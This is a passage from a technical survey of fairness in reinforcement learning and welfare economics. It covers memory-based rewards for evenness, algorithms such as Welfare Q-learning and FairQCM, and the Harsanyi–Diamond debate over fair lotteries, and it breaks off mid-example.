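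Some preferences that sound similar fail the axioms. Suppose a designer ranks policies by the average amount for the worst-off person and uses the better-off person's amount only to break ties. Then totals of (5, 7) are better than (5, 6), which are better than (4, 100). But any mixture of (5, 7) and (4, 100), however small the chance of (4, 100), gives the worst-off person less than 5 on average and so ranks below (5, 6). Continuity fails because no mixture is exactly as good as (5, 6).

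Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a minimum expected return can violate both continuity and independence. The hospital manager, for example, wants as many appointments as possible, provided that the poorer district can expect at least 40. The manager prefers a plan that gives the richer district 60 and the poorer one 40 to a plan that gives the richer district 120 and the poorer one none, because the second plan breaks the condition. But if each plan is mixed, half and half, with a third that gives the richer district 20 and the poorer one 80, both mixtures meet the condition. The manager then prefers the mixture with the second plan, because its expected total is 110 appointments rather than 100. A memory reward can instead penalise every run in which the poorer district gets fewer than 40, but the manager must then decide how many extra appointments would make up for such a run.

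### The axiom that evenness breaks

Bowling and colleagues also identify what a preference needs, beyond the four axioms, for a reward without memory. They call the extra condition temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $t$ now stand for a single transition, $A$ and $B$ for any two lotteries over histories, and $t\cdot A$ for the lottery in which $t$ happens first and $A$ follows. The axiom requires

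$$p\,(t\cdot A)+(1-p)\,B\;\sim\;p\,(t\cdot B)+(1-p)\,A,\qquad\text{with } p=\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)},$$

where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as" and $\gamma(t)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that may differ between transitions. In terms of utility, the advantage of $A$ over $B$ must shrink by the factor $\gamma(t)$ when $t$ comes first. If $\gamma(t)=1$, someone who faces two histories with equal probability must not care which of them has $t$ added to its beginning.

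Their Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function of the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

with zero utility for the empty history. Applied repeatedly, this formula gives a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The main step of the proof is short. Take a single history $h$ for $A$ and the empty history for $B$. Writing the axiom in utilities and multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ leaves $u(t\cdot h)=u(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$, so the reward $r(t)$ is just the utility of the transition on its own. Bowling and colleagues also provide a formal version of the theorem in the proof language Lean 4.

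Evenness breaks the new axiom within two steps. Score each run by the worse-off person's total, and let $t$ be "help Ann", $A$ "help Bob" and $B$ "help Ann". Helping Ann and then Bob scores 1. Helping Ann twice scores 0, and so does helping either person once. The two sides of the axiom are therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\cdot 1+\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\cdot 0=\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\cdot 0+\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\cdot 0=0.$$

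The left side is at least one half for every permitted $\gamma$, so no discount makes the two sides equal. Other measures of evenness have the same problem. If Ann and Bob count equally, helping Ann once is as good as helping Bob once. The difference is zero, and multiplying it by any factor cannot produce a preference for (1, 1) over (2, 0).

Adding the running totals to the state fixes this. "Help Bob" becomes "help Bob when the totals are (1, 0)", which is worth 1 because it raises the smaller total. Helping Ann with the same totals is worth 0. With $\gamma=1$, both sides of the axiom now equal one half.

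The theorem applies to preferences over every conceivable history, so a violation does not rule out a Markov reward for a particular process. For example, if Bob can never catch up with Ann, rewarding the agent for helping him still expresses maximin.

### What the memory costs

For Ann and Bob the repair is cheap. Over ten steps there are 66 possible pairs of running totals, including the pair at the start. With more people the number grows quickly. If an agent gives one unit to one of ten people at each of 100 steps, the number of possible lists of final totals is

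$$\binom{109}{9}\approx 4.3\text{ trillion}.$$

Counting the lists that can occur at earlier steps brings the total to about 47 trillion, and each has to be combined with whatever else the state describes. The number of lists is still tiny compared with the $10^{100}$ possible sequences of recipients, because evenness of totals doesn't require the agent to remember the order in which people received help.

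The agent can sometimes remember even less. If the ten people are otherwise interchangeable, it needs only the sorted list of totals, and there are about 6.3 million such lists after 100 steps. This shortcut fails if, for example, some people are harder to reach than others, because the agent then has to know whose total is low. With perfect memory, the number of states grows without limit as runs get longer, so Kumar and Yeoh propose discounting the past. If the remembered totals shrink by a tenth at each step before the agent adds the latest unit, no total can exceed 10, however long the run. The drawback is that going without help a hundred steps ago gives someone almost no claim to help now.

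*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out a practical drawback of including accumulated rewards in the state. The agent must keep receiving rewards after training because it uses them to choose actions, whereas an ordinary agent no longer needs them once it has learned its policy. This is easy if help means an appointment, which the agent can count itself. But if help means how much a patient's health improves, the hospital has to measure that improvement for as long as it uses the agent.

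### Memory rewards among 17 kinds of objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 kinds of objective and prove, for every pair, whether one can express all the policy orderings that the other can. One of the 17 is the reward machine, which has a finite number of internal states, changes state as the run unfolds, and selects a reward for each transition. A reward machine that counts Ann's and Bob's units is a memory reward. An arbitrary function of the whole run, averaged over runs, is more general and covers every form of ex post evenness.

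A function of a single return can express just as much if the rewards give every run a different return. With a discount factor of 0.1 and rewards of 1 for helping Ann and 2 for helping Bob, the run Ann, Bob, Ann has a return of 1.21, and its digits show who was helped at each step. A function can then turn each return into any score the designer wants. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on unlimited precision. An ordinary computer number holds about 16 digits, so it could record only about the first 16 steps.

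Their hierarchy places functions of the occupancy measure above functions of the run. They also prove that functions of the occupancy measure are as expressive as functions of the entire distribution over runs. Both results assume policies without memory, for which the occupancy measure determines that distribution. As their appendix notes, a reward machine can give different amounts to two policies that have memory and share an occupancy measure. Alternation and the single coin toss are such a pair, and they show which objectives can express which judgements once policies may have memory:

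| Objective | Can it rank alternation above the single toss? | Can it rank the single toss above both "always Ann" and "always Bob"? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | No | No |
| Reward machine | Yes | No |
| Any function of the run, averaged over runs | Yes | No |
| Any function of the occupancy measure | No | Yes |
| Any function of the distribution over runs | Yes | Yes |

Subramani and colleagues wonder whether going beyond functions of the run gains much. When only finitely many runs are possible, any preference that a function of the run can't capture must violate independence or continuity. The answer depends on whether an equal chance has value in itself, which the next section discusses.

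### One run or many

Many algorithms optimise the evenness of the average run even when the user cares about individual runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study goals that depend on the share of time an agent spends in each state. Let $d_n$ be these shares over $n$ runs taken together, and $F$ the score. They distinguish

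$$\zeta_n(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[F(d_n)\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\zeta_\infty(\pi)=F\left(\mathbb{E}[d_n]\right).$$

When $n=1$, the first expression measures ex post evenness. As $n$ grows, it approaches the second expression, which measures ex ante evenness. Intermediate values of $n$ are useful when the same people live through several runs. For example, if a run is one day at a clinic and patients judge the clinic by the month, $n$ is about 30. The two expressions are equal for a linear score, so the distinction does not arise in ordinary reinforcement learning.

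Suppose $F$ is twice the smaller of Ann's and Bob's shares, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Alternation scores 1 for every $n$. An agent that tosses one coin per run scores 0 over a single run, about 0.92 over 100 runs, and 1 in the limit.

Mutti and colleagues limit how much a designer can lose by optimising the wrong expression. Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the best policy for $n$ runs and $\pi^*$ the best for infinitely many. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

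$$\left|\zeta_n(\pi^\dagger)-\zeta_n(\pi^*)\right|\le 4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the length of a run, $S$ the number of states, and $L$ a limit on how steeply $F$ can change. The loss shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. As a guide to how many runs are enough, though, the bound is very loose. With two states, ten steps, $L=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it falls below 1 only after about 43,000 runs, and a score between 0 and 1 can never be off by more than 1 anyway.

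Their numerical tests, which are more informative about single runs, compare the two kinds of policy in three very small processes, with 1,000 runs of each. In the first, an agent has six steps to spread its time over three states. The best policy for single runs uses the agent's history to divide its time equally in every run. The best policy for the average chooses at random in all three states, so some of its runs are uneven. In the second, an investor with five steps tries to avoid bad outcomes, and the policy with memory does significantly better because it can respond to earlier gains and losses. In the third, the agent has 12 steps to copy an expert who spends one third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. Only the policy with memory matches these shares in every run. Mutti and colleagues chose the processes for their simplicity, so the tests show that the loss can be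 substantial but not how common it is.

The policies with memory were found by making the whole history part of the state and giving the score as reward at the end. The number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the method is manageable for six steps but not for 100.

A better algorithm cannot always avoid this. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) proves that deciding whether some policy reaches a given score in a single run is NP-hard, even for smooth convex objectives. To see why, suppose parcels of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go to Ann or Bob. A perfectly even division exists only if the sizes can be split into two groups with the same sum, and no known method can determine this quickly in every case. The same paper shows that a policy with memory never needs to randomise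 to achieve the best average score over single runs, although randomising can make people's prospects more equal.

### Learning with the geometric mean

Fan and colleagues also average the welfare of each run, because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair every time. They concentrate on the geometric mean, often called Nash welfare. To prove that finding the best policy is hard, they start from a problem about dividing indivisible goods. Each state of the process is an item, and each action gives the item to one of the users, who may value it differently, so choosing a policy means choosing a division of the items. Computer scientists already knew that approximating the best geometric mean in this problem is hard beyond some fixed level of accuracy, so approximating the best policy is hard beyond that level too. An efficient method exists if the designer instead wants to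 maximize the geometric mean of expected totals.

An agent that ignores the past can score much worse than one that remembers it. In one of their examples, a random one of $n$ people receives a unit. The agent then chooses one person to leave out and gives everyone else a unit. An agent that remembers who received the first unit leaves that person out, and everyone ends up with 1. An agent without memory picks the right person only with probability $1/n$. Otherwise someone ends up with nothing and the geometric mean is 0. Its expected geometric mean is therefore $1/n$, which for ten people is 0.1, compared with 1 for the agent that remembers.

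Their algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, avoids storing a separate entry for every list of running totals. For each state and action it stores a forecast $Q(s,a)$ of how much each person will receive from then on. It keeps the running totals $x$ separately and, after $c$ steps, chooses the action that maximises

$$W\left(x+\gamma^{c}\,Q(s,a)\right).$$

With one state, ten actions and ten people, the forecasts are only 100 numbers. But the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy, because when it updates a forecast, it assumes that later actions will maximise the welfare of future amounts alone, as if everyone were starting again from zero.

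Fan and colleagues state that the forecasts always converge, but their proof requires each update to bring any two tables of forecasts closer together, which can fail when two actions are nearly tied. Suppose one table forecasts (2.01, 1) after one action and (1, 2) after another, while a second table forecasts (2, 1) and (1, 2.01). No entry differs by more than 0.01. But the geometric mean is higher for the first action in the first table and for the second action in the second table, so the forecasts passed back to the previous state differ by more than 1. The algorithm may still converge in practice, as it appeared to do in the experiments.

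The experiments used two small grid worlds and averaged results over 50 runs. In the first, a taxi serves several routes, each counted as a separate user, and can carry only one passenger at a time. Fan and colleagues compared their algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, with three alternatives: the best fixed weights they could find, the same forecasts without running totals, and a rotation among policies that each serve one route. Welfare Q-learning achieved the highest geometric mean and the second-highest total. Fixed weights produced the highest total but the lowest geometric mean, because no set of weights led the taxi to serve every route. The rotation came close to the best geometric mean after a search found that the taxi should switch routes every 227 steps.

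In the second grid world, an agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear at random and may disappear. Welfare Q-learning again had the highest geometric mean, while the rotation did clearly worse than before because it ignored nearby items of the wrong kind. The agent with fixed weights tended to neglect swords, but when the experimenters raised the value of a sword to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems. The agent that maximised the geometric mean kept roughly the same balance, since multiplying one total by a constant doesn't change which policy has the highest geometric mean.

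### Even at the end or even throughout

A run can end perfectly even after being very uneven along the way. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. The first sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The second sends 10,000 a month to each. Under both plans, each country ends up with 40,000 doses, but under the first, country A is ahead by 20,000 after one month, 40,000 after two and 20,000 after three.

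Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four kinds of fairness by when a run is assessed. Long-term fairness is assessed only at the end, periodic fairness at regular intervals, and anytime fairness at every step. Bounded fairness is assessed whenever some condition holds, such as after each million doses. All four use totals since the beginning of the run, unlike the simultaneous segments view.

If the designer turns each moment's totals into one score and then adds up the scores, the result no longer shows who was ahead. Giving four doughnuts to Ann, Bob, Ann and Bob produces gaps of 1, 0, 1 and 0 in the running totals, and so does giving them to Ann, Bob, Bob and Ann. But Ann is ahead both times in the first sequence, while each person is ahead once in the second. One of the paper's formulas gives the two sequences different scores. At each moment, it takes the difference between each person's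 running total and the average across people. It then adds up each person's differences over time, squares each person's sum, and takes the negative of the total. The first sequence scores −2 and the second scores 0.

The paper also shows that a finite memory can keep track of how each person is doing if and only if that status takes finitely many values and a machine with finitely many internal states can work it out by reading through the run. "Who received the last doughnut" meets this condition. A running total in an endless run does not, because it can grow without limit. In a run of fixed length the totals are bounded, so a finite memory is always enough in principle, though it may be far too large to learn with.

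Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, adds imagined cases to ordinary Q-learning to help the agent learn faster. It can do this because the running totals affect the reward but not how the world responds. Suppose the agent gives Ann a doughnut when she has three and Bob has five. It can work out what the reward would have been if Ann had had four and Bob six, and learn from that case as well. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the version that uses a table finds the best policy under standard conditions.

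One experiment tested a neural-network version of FairQCM in a simulated doughnut shop. The shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps, and each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8. A doughnut given to someone who is absent goes to waste. The reward at each step is the sum of $\ln(\text{total}+1)$ over the customers, where each total is the number of doughnuts that customer has received, or zero if the doughnut is wasted. Over ten repetitions, FairQCM scored higher than agents that stored the full totals, stored only the differences from the lowest total, reset their memory whenever all totals were equal, or used a recurrent network to learn what to remember. The recurrent network learned to avoid waste sooner than the others.

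The second test was a simulated bank that lends to two groups of two applicants over 40 steps. Members of one group initially repay with probability 0.5 and members of the other with probability 0.9. The bank has to make a profit of at least 10 per cent while keeping the number of loans to each group similar. All the methods reached the profit target, and FairQCM kept the number of loans to each group closest.

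The comparison with full totals in the doughnut shop is the most informative, because both agents remember the same things and differ in their use of imagined cases. But FairQCM also trained on batches of 2,048 examples, while the agent with full totals used batches of 64. The result therefore shows that FairQCM needs less experience of the environment, but it doesn't establish any saving in computation.

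The rewards in these tests also differ from the construction of Bowling and colleagues in that the agent earns the current score at every step, not the change in score. Before discounting, a doughnut given at the first step therefore counts toward the reward 100 times, while one given at the last step counts only once. Such a reward expresses anytime fairness. A designer who cares only about the final totals should reward the change in score instead.

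### Is this just a matter of enlarging the state?

Bowling and colleagues concede that, under the four classical axioms, the reward hypothesis holds "trivially" if the reward may depend on the whole history. A critic could object that capturing evenness with a memory-based reward therefore shows nothing specific about evenness, since any goal can be expressed as a reward once the state is large enough.

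The objection is right that such a reward exists for ex post evenness, but the size of the memory matters. If the state contains the whole history, the agent never visits the same state twice in a run, and when runs are long it rarely sees the same state again in later ones. It then learns little from experience unless it can recognise that different histories call for the same action. Storing running totals instead gives histories that are equivalent for this purpose the same state. Neural networks can also discover such similarities by themselves, as the recurrent network in the doughnut shop did to some extent, but that network scored lower than the agent that stored the totals and learned from imagined cases.

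Adding memory also loses part of the appeal of a scalar reward. The agent still receives one number per step, but its state has to contain a total for every person. The state therefore tracks the separate amounts that Vamplew and colleagues want to put in the reward, and the designer still has to choose the welfare function that combines them.

Adding memory does not make every goal expressible as a reward. No reward can capture a preference for even expected totals, even if the state records the opening coin toss and everything after it.

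## When people should have fair chances as well as fair outcomes

No reward can express a preference for even expected totals, but this matters only if an equal chance has value of its own, even to the person who ends up with nothing. Since the 1950s, economists have argued about whether it does. The argument began with a theorem that seems to leave no room for evenness in either people's chances or what they receive.

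### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, imagined an observer who judges what is best for a group. The observer and the members of the group all rank lotteries over social outcomes. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the premises as follows:

- Each person's ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it follows the expected value of some utility $U_i$.
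- The observer's ranking also satisfies them, so it follows the expected value of some $W$.
- The Pareto principle holds. If everyone finds two lotteries equally good, so does the observer. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

Then there are positive weights $a_i$ and a constant $b$ such that, for every lottery $p$,

$$W(p)=a_1U_1(p)+\dots+a_nU_n(p)+b.$$

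The idea of the proof is simple. By the Pareto principle, the observer's score depends only on the list of people's expected utilities, so $W(p)=w(U_1(p),\dots,U_n(p))$. If a coin decides between two lotteries, everybody's expected utility is an average, and so is the observer's. Therefore

$$w(\alpha u+(1-\alpha)v)=\alpha\,w(u)+(1-\alpha)\,w(v)$$

for any two attainable lists $u$ and $v$, and only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves this way. As with Markov rewards for people's expected totals, the observer can choose only fixed exchange rates between people.

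The theorem rules out caring about how evenly utility is spread, but it allows caring about how evenly help is spread. Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes how people choose between gambles and does not necessarily measure how well off they are. The examples below set this problem aside by assuming that a person's total measures how well off that person is, and that a risky prospect is as good for someone as its expected total.

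Under that assumption, anyone who wants totals to be even has to give up one of the premises. Ex ante evenness violates the observer's independence axiom, and ex post evenness violates the Pareto principle. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a fair coin decides whether Ann and Bob get (9, 81) or (81, 9) under one plan, and (25, 64) or (64, 25) under another. Each person expects 45 from the first plan and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But the sum of the square roots is always 12 under the first plan and 13 under the second, so an observer who uses that sum prefers the second plan even though both people prefer the first.

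### Diamond's coin

In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to the premise about the observer. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives the example with these numbers:

| Option | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann for certain | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Coin | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |

The good is indivisible, so one person always gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Diamond thought flipping a coin was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

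This preference breaks independence. Suppose the observer treats the two people alike, so that (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally good. Independence then requires that mixing each of them, half and half, with (4, 0) gives two equally good mixtures. But the first mixture is (4, 0) for certain, and the second is the coin, which the observer prefers. If the observer slightly favours Ann instead, independence requires the coin to rank between the two certain outcomes, so it can't be better than both.

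Even a reward with full memory cannot rank the coin above both certain outcomes, since the coin's expected return is the average of theirs.

Many people share Diamond's intuition. The economist Mark Machina describes a mother who has one present and two children and would rather draw lots than pick a child. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, because people with equal rights deserve an equal footing and because nothing else guards against partiality. Only the first reason gives value to the chance itself. Someone who cares only about outcomes can accept the second, since a biased official produces bad outcomes over time.

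### A welfare function that favours the coin

Dropping independence altogether would leave the observer with almost no structure. Epstein and Segal replace it with a weaker axiom, mixture symmetry. If lotteries $p$ and $q$ are equally good, then for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q\;\sim\;(1-\alpha)p+\alpha q .$$

If it doesn't matter whether Ann or Bob gets the kidney, it also doesn't matter which of them has the one-third chance and which has the two-thirds chance. Independence would also make every such mixture exactly as good as $p$.

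A second axiom, randomisation preference, covers Diamond's case. If the observer finds $p$ and $q$ equally good, but one person prefers $p$ and another prefers $q$, then a fair coin toss between $p$ and $q$ is better than either. Given continuity and the Pareto principle, the two axioms together are equivalent to requiring that the fair coin be the single best mixture of $p$ and $q$ whenever the observer is indifferent between them and somebody isn't.

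The theorem is that an observer who respects the Pareto principle and continuity satisfies both axioms if and only if the welfare function is quadratic in people's expected utilities, rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses, and always ranks an even mixture of two different but equally good lists above both. A version that treats everyone alike is

$$W(u)=\lambda\sum_i u_i^2+\sum_{i\neq j}u_iu_j,\qquad 0\le\lambda<1,$$

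for positive utilities. Up to a constant factor this equals

$$\mu^2-K\,\mathrm{var}(u),\qquad K=\frac{1-\lambda}{n+\lambda-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the $n$ utilities and $\mathrm{var}(u)$ their variance across people. The closer $\lambda$ is to 1, the less the spread matters, and at $\lambda=1$ the ranking is that of the plain sum.

With two people and $\lambda=0$, the score is proportional to the product of their expected totals. If Ann is certain to get the good, the score is $4\times0=0$. The fair coin scores $2\times2=4$, and a coin that favours either person by two to one scores 3.56.

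A quadratic function satisfies mixture symmetry because it traces a parabola along the straight line between any two lists of utilities. If the two lists score the same, the parabola is symmetric about the midpoint, as mixture symmetry requires. Other concave functions usually fail. For example, the sum of square roots gives expected totals of (9, 1) and (4, 4) the same score, 4, but a mixture of one quarter (9, 1) and three quarters (4, 4) scores 4.094, while the reverse mixture scores 4.107. A designer who accepts mixture symmetry therefore cannot apply Atkinson's measure with $\varepsilon=1/2$ to expected totals. The geometric mean is allowed for two people, since it ranks lists as the product does and that product is quadratic. For three people the product is cubic, so the geometric mean no longer qualifies.

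Expected totals are linear in the occupancy measure, so this welfare function is a quadratic occupancy objective.

### Nature's lottery

Harsanyi answered in a 1975 article on whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He argued that the observer should follow the same rules of rational choice as everyone else. Sen replied that this assumes what is in dispute, because Diamond's example tests those rules. Harsanyi also denied that lotteries create equality. Segal summarises this point in *Randomization and Fairness* by saying that one person ends up with something and the other with nothing, whether or not a coin is tossed.

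A deeper reply is that, although chances matter, an official lottery may be unnecessary because there has already been "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Before birth, nobody knew who would be Ann and who would be Bob. Tossing a coin makes the outcome no fairer if random genes and accidents have already given each person a fair chance.

Epstein and Segal agree that a second lottery may be pointless, but they use this point to support their own view. In their example, surgeons can exchange organs between people without risk or cost. When someone's kidney fails, society could leave that person with the loss, or pick a citizen at random and force an exchange. A utilitarian who adds up utilities finds the two policies equally good, which few people would accept. Under the quadratic function the forced exchange is worse, because illness has already acted as a lottery and people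 no longer have equal claims to a healthy organ.

A drawback of this answer is that the model does not determine the point from which chances are counted. Suppose the army must draft either a person with green eyes or one with blue eyes. If the observer finds the two choices equally good, tossing a coin is better than always drafting the green-eyed person. But someone who counts from before birth can regard eye colour as the lottery, and then the coin is unnecessary. Epstein and Segal leave that choice open. A designer who wants fair chances for patients similarly has to decide whether the bad luck of falling ill counts as part of the lottery or as a reason to hold one.

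### Counting the chance as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to value fair lotteries without giving up independence. Bob receives nothing whether he loses a fair draw or is never considered, but these are different outcomes because in the first he had a chance and in the second he was also treated unfairly. Once the description includes this difference, the coin mixes "(4, 0) after a fair draw" with "(0, 4) after a fair draw", rather than (4, 0) with (0, 4), and both can be better than (4, 0) without a draw.

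A reward can use this idea if the run includes a record of the draw. Suppose the environment provides a fair coin, assigns heads to Ann and tails to Bob, and records the toss. The agent earns 4 for delivering the good, plus $b$ if the recipient matches the toss and minus $b$ if not.

| Policy | Chances (Ann, Bob) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Give to Ann without tossing | (1, 0) | 4 |
| Toss and follow the result | (½, ½) | $4+b$ |
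| Toss, then give to Ann anyway | (1, 0) | $4+\tfrac12b-\tfrac12b=4$ |
| Toss and always do the opposite | (½, ½) | $4-b$ |
| Choose at random in private, with no recorded toss | (½, ½) | 4 |

The reward is higher for a genuine lottery than for a decision made in advance, and a sham lottery earns no credit. Without the penalty, the sham would earn half the bonus, because it looks the same as a genuine lottery when the coin lands heads. But the reward does not measure how equal the chances are, since three of the policies give Ann and Bob equal chances and earn three different amounts. When the agent randomises in private, each run is identical to one in which it had chosen Ann or Bob all along, so no reward can distinguish the two cases, even if it depends on the full history.

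How serious this is depends on why people value lotteries. If a lottery is valuable partly because it protects people from partiality, as the judge in the longboat case thought, Ann and Bob have good reason to prefer a draw they can check. A reward for following a recorded lottery may fit what they want better than a measure of chances would. But someone who values equal chances for their own sake has no reason to penalise the agent that always does the opposite of the toss.

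Fleurbaey finds Broome's approach legitimate but would prefer an explicit account of how much a fair chance adds. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) provide a framework for one in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*. In it, the value of a person's situation after the draw can depend on what that person would have received in the other possible states and on how likely those states were. This includes ex ante fairness in the description of the outcome, but the designer still has to say how the missed chances count. It is also unclear how detailed the description should be. Almost any outcome becomes a lottery when described in more detail, and Mongin and Pivato report an argument by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse that an observer who keeps refining the description can switch back and forth between two options forever.

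### Why not toss the coin again?

Suppose the coin lands heads and Ann is about to receive the good. The observer again faces the choice between giving it to Ann for certain and tossing a coin. If tossing was better before, it seems better now, and the same reasoning applies after every toss, so nobody ever receives the good. Broome, Roger Myerson and Peter Hammond have raised this objection.

Epstein and Segal reply that the two situations differ because Bob has already had his chance. An observer who remembers this should judge what remains as part of the original plan. Suppose that at the start the plan led to a lottery $q$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the present situation. If $V$ was the observer's score at the start, the score for a continuation $p$ is now

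$$V^*(p)=V(\alpha q+(1-\alpha)p).$$

The observer still takes the lottery $q$ into account even though it can no longer happen, and so never wants to overturn a plan that was best at the start.

In a small example, two people share two units of money and one indivisible unit of health, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. An observer scores each plan by multiplying the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7 and the score is 49. Suppose person 1 wins the toss. If the observer now starts afresh, keeping the plan scores $12\times2=24$, while giving both units of money to person 2 scores $10\times3=30$. The observer therefore breaks the promise to give each person one unit of money.

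The updated score takes into account that, had the coin landed the other way, the utilities would have been 2 and 12. Up to a constant factor it is

$$(u_1+2)(u_2+12).$$

Keeping the plan now scores $14\times14=196$, and moving the money scores $12\times15=180$. The updated function is still quadratic, but it gives less weight to the person who had more to gain from the result that did not occur, in this example person 2.

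The reply works, but it requires the agent to know at each step which lotteries have taken place and what else they might have led to. An agent that loses this record, for example because someone restarts it after the toss, has reason to toss again. Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that the reply can restore consistency over time, but they consider a different fault of ex ante evenness more serious.

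### Worse whatever happens

Fleurbaey describes a change in the climate that will either help people near the poles and harm people at low latitudes, or do the reverse. In both cases the resulting distribution is much worse than without the change. But nobody knows which region will gain, so nobody's expected well-being falls.

Suppose each region has 4 units without the change. With the change, one region ends up with 8 and the other with nothing, and each region is equally likely to get the 8. Each region's expected amount is still 4, so the change does no harm by the standard of ex ante evenness. If the lucky region got 9 instead, each region's expected amount would be 4.5 and the change would count as an improvement by that standard, even though it is certain to leave half the people with nothing.

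The principle at stake is dominance, which means that one option cannot be better than another if it leads to a worse distribution in every possible state. Fleurbaey supports this by imagining an adviser who shares the observer's values and knows the true state. The adviser would reject the climate change in either state. The observer can work this out without knowing the state, and so has no reason to ignore the advice.

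Dominance also counts against Diamond's coin. If (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally good, the outcome is exactly as good as (4, 0) whichever way the coin lands. Someone who wants to keep the coin but reject the climate change can argue that a kidney is indivisible, while the unevenness caused by the climate is avoidable. But ex ante evenness depends only on people's expected totals, so it can't capture that distinction, which depends on what actually happens to them.

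The Pareto principle still supports ex ante evenness, since neither region objects to the change beforehand. Fleurbaey answers that people's agreement carries less weight when it rests on ignorance. If a coin decides between (4, 0) and (0, 4), both people may find the gamble as good as 2 units each. But the observer knows that one of them will lose and would have preferred the 2 units. Agreement can also rest on conflicting beliefs. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a project gives Ann 20 and Bob −10 in one state, and the reverse in the other. Each thinks the state that favours them has a probability of 0.6, so each expects a gain of 8. Both therefore support the project, though they disagree about which state is more likely.

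### The expected equal equivalent

The usual form of ex post evenness, the expected value of $\sum_i f(x_i)$, satisfies dominance but can rank options against everyone's preferences. Suppose a coin flip gives Ann and Bob either 9 each or 1 each, and the alternative is 4.5 each for certain. They always receive the same amount, so no inequality can arise, and both prefer the coin, which gives each an expected 5. But with the square root as $f$, the coin scores 4 and the certain option 4.24. The $f$ chosen to express a dislike of inequality also makes the observer more cautious than the people who bear the risk.

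Fleurbaey avoids this by averaging the equally distributed equivalent, the amount $e$ which, given to everyone, would be as good as the actual distribution. If state $s$ has probability $\pi_s$ and leads to the totals $x^s$, the score is

$$\sum_s \pi_s\,e(x^s).$$

Three requirements lead to this formula:

- The ranking satisfies dominance.
- If everyone faces the same risk and always gets the same amount as everyone else, a higher expected total for all is better.
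- If there is no risk, more for everyone is better.

The derivation first replaces the actual distribution in each state with its equal equivalent, which by dominance leaves the plan as good as before. Everyone then faces the same risk, so the plan with the higher expected equivalent must be better. To deal with ties, the proof adds a tiny amount to one plan and subtracts it from the other. For the two regions, with the square root as $f$, the equivalent of (8, 0) is 2, so the climate change lowers the score from 4 to 2. For the coin that gives both people 9 or both 1, the score is 5, which matches what they want.

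The score is an average over runs, so a memory reward can express it by counting each change in $e$ instead of each change in $\sum_i f(x_i)$. The two rewards differ only in how they rank choices that involve risk. But the formula gives Diamond's coin the same score as choosing Ann for certain, so a reward that uses it can't favor fair chances unless the description of the outcome includes them.

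### What one person's gamble has to do with another

The equal equivalent loses separability. Suppose Bob's total is fixed, and Ann can have either 2 units for certain or an equal chance of 5 units or nothing. The table uses the square root as $f$.

| Bob's fixed total | Score if Ann takes 2 | Score if Ann takes the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | Gamble |
| 4 | 2.91 | 2.74 | Certain 2 |

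Ann's expected total is higher with the gamble, but whether she should take it depends on Bob's total, which the gamble doesn't affect. Fleurbaey points out that, in practice, the people who face no risk at all are the dead, so the formula could make a decision about future patients depend on how well past ones fared. The observer could leave the dead out, but then the ranking of two plans might change just because someone had died in the meantime.

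No cleverer formula removes this problem. Suppose that, when only some people face a risk and they all share it equally, the observer must follow their expected totals and ignore everyone else. Compare three plans:

| Plan | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ann gambles | (4.01, 2) | (0.01, 2) |
| Both gamble | (2.99, 2.99) | (0.99, 0.99) |

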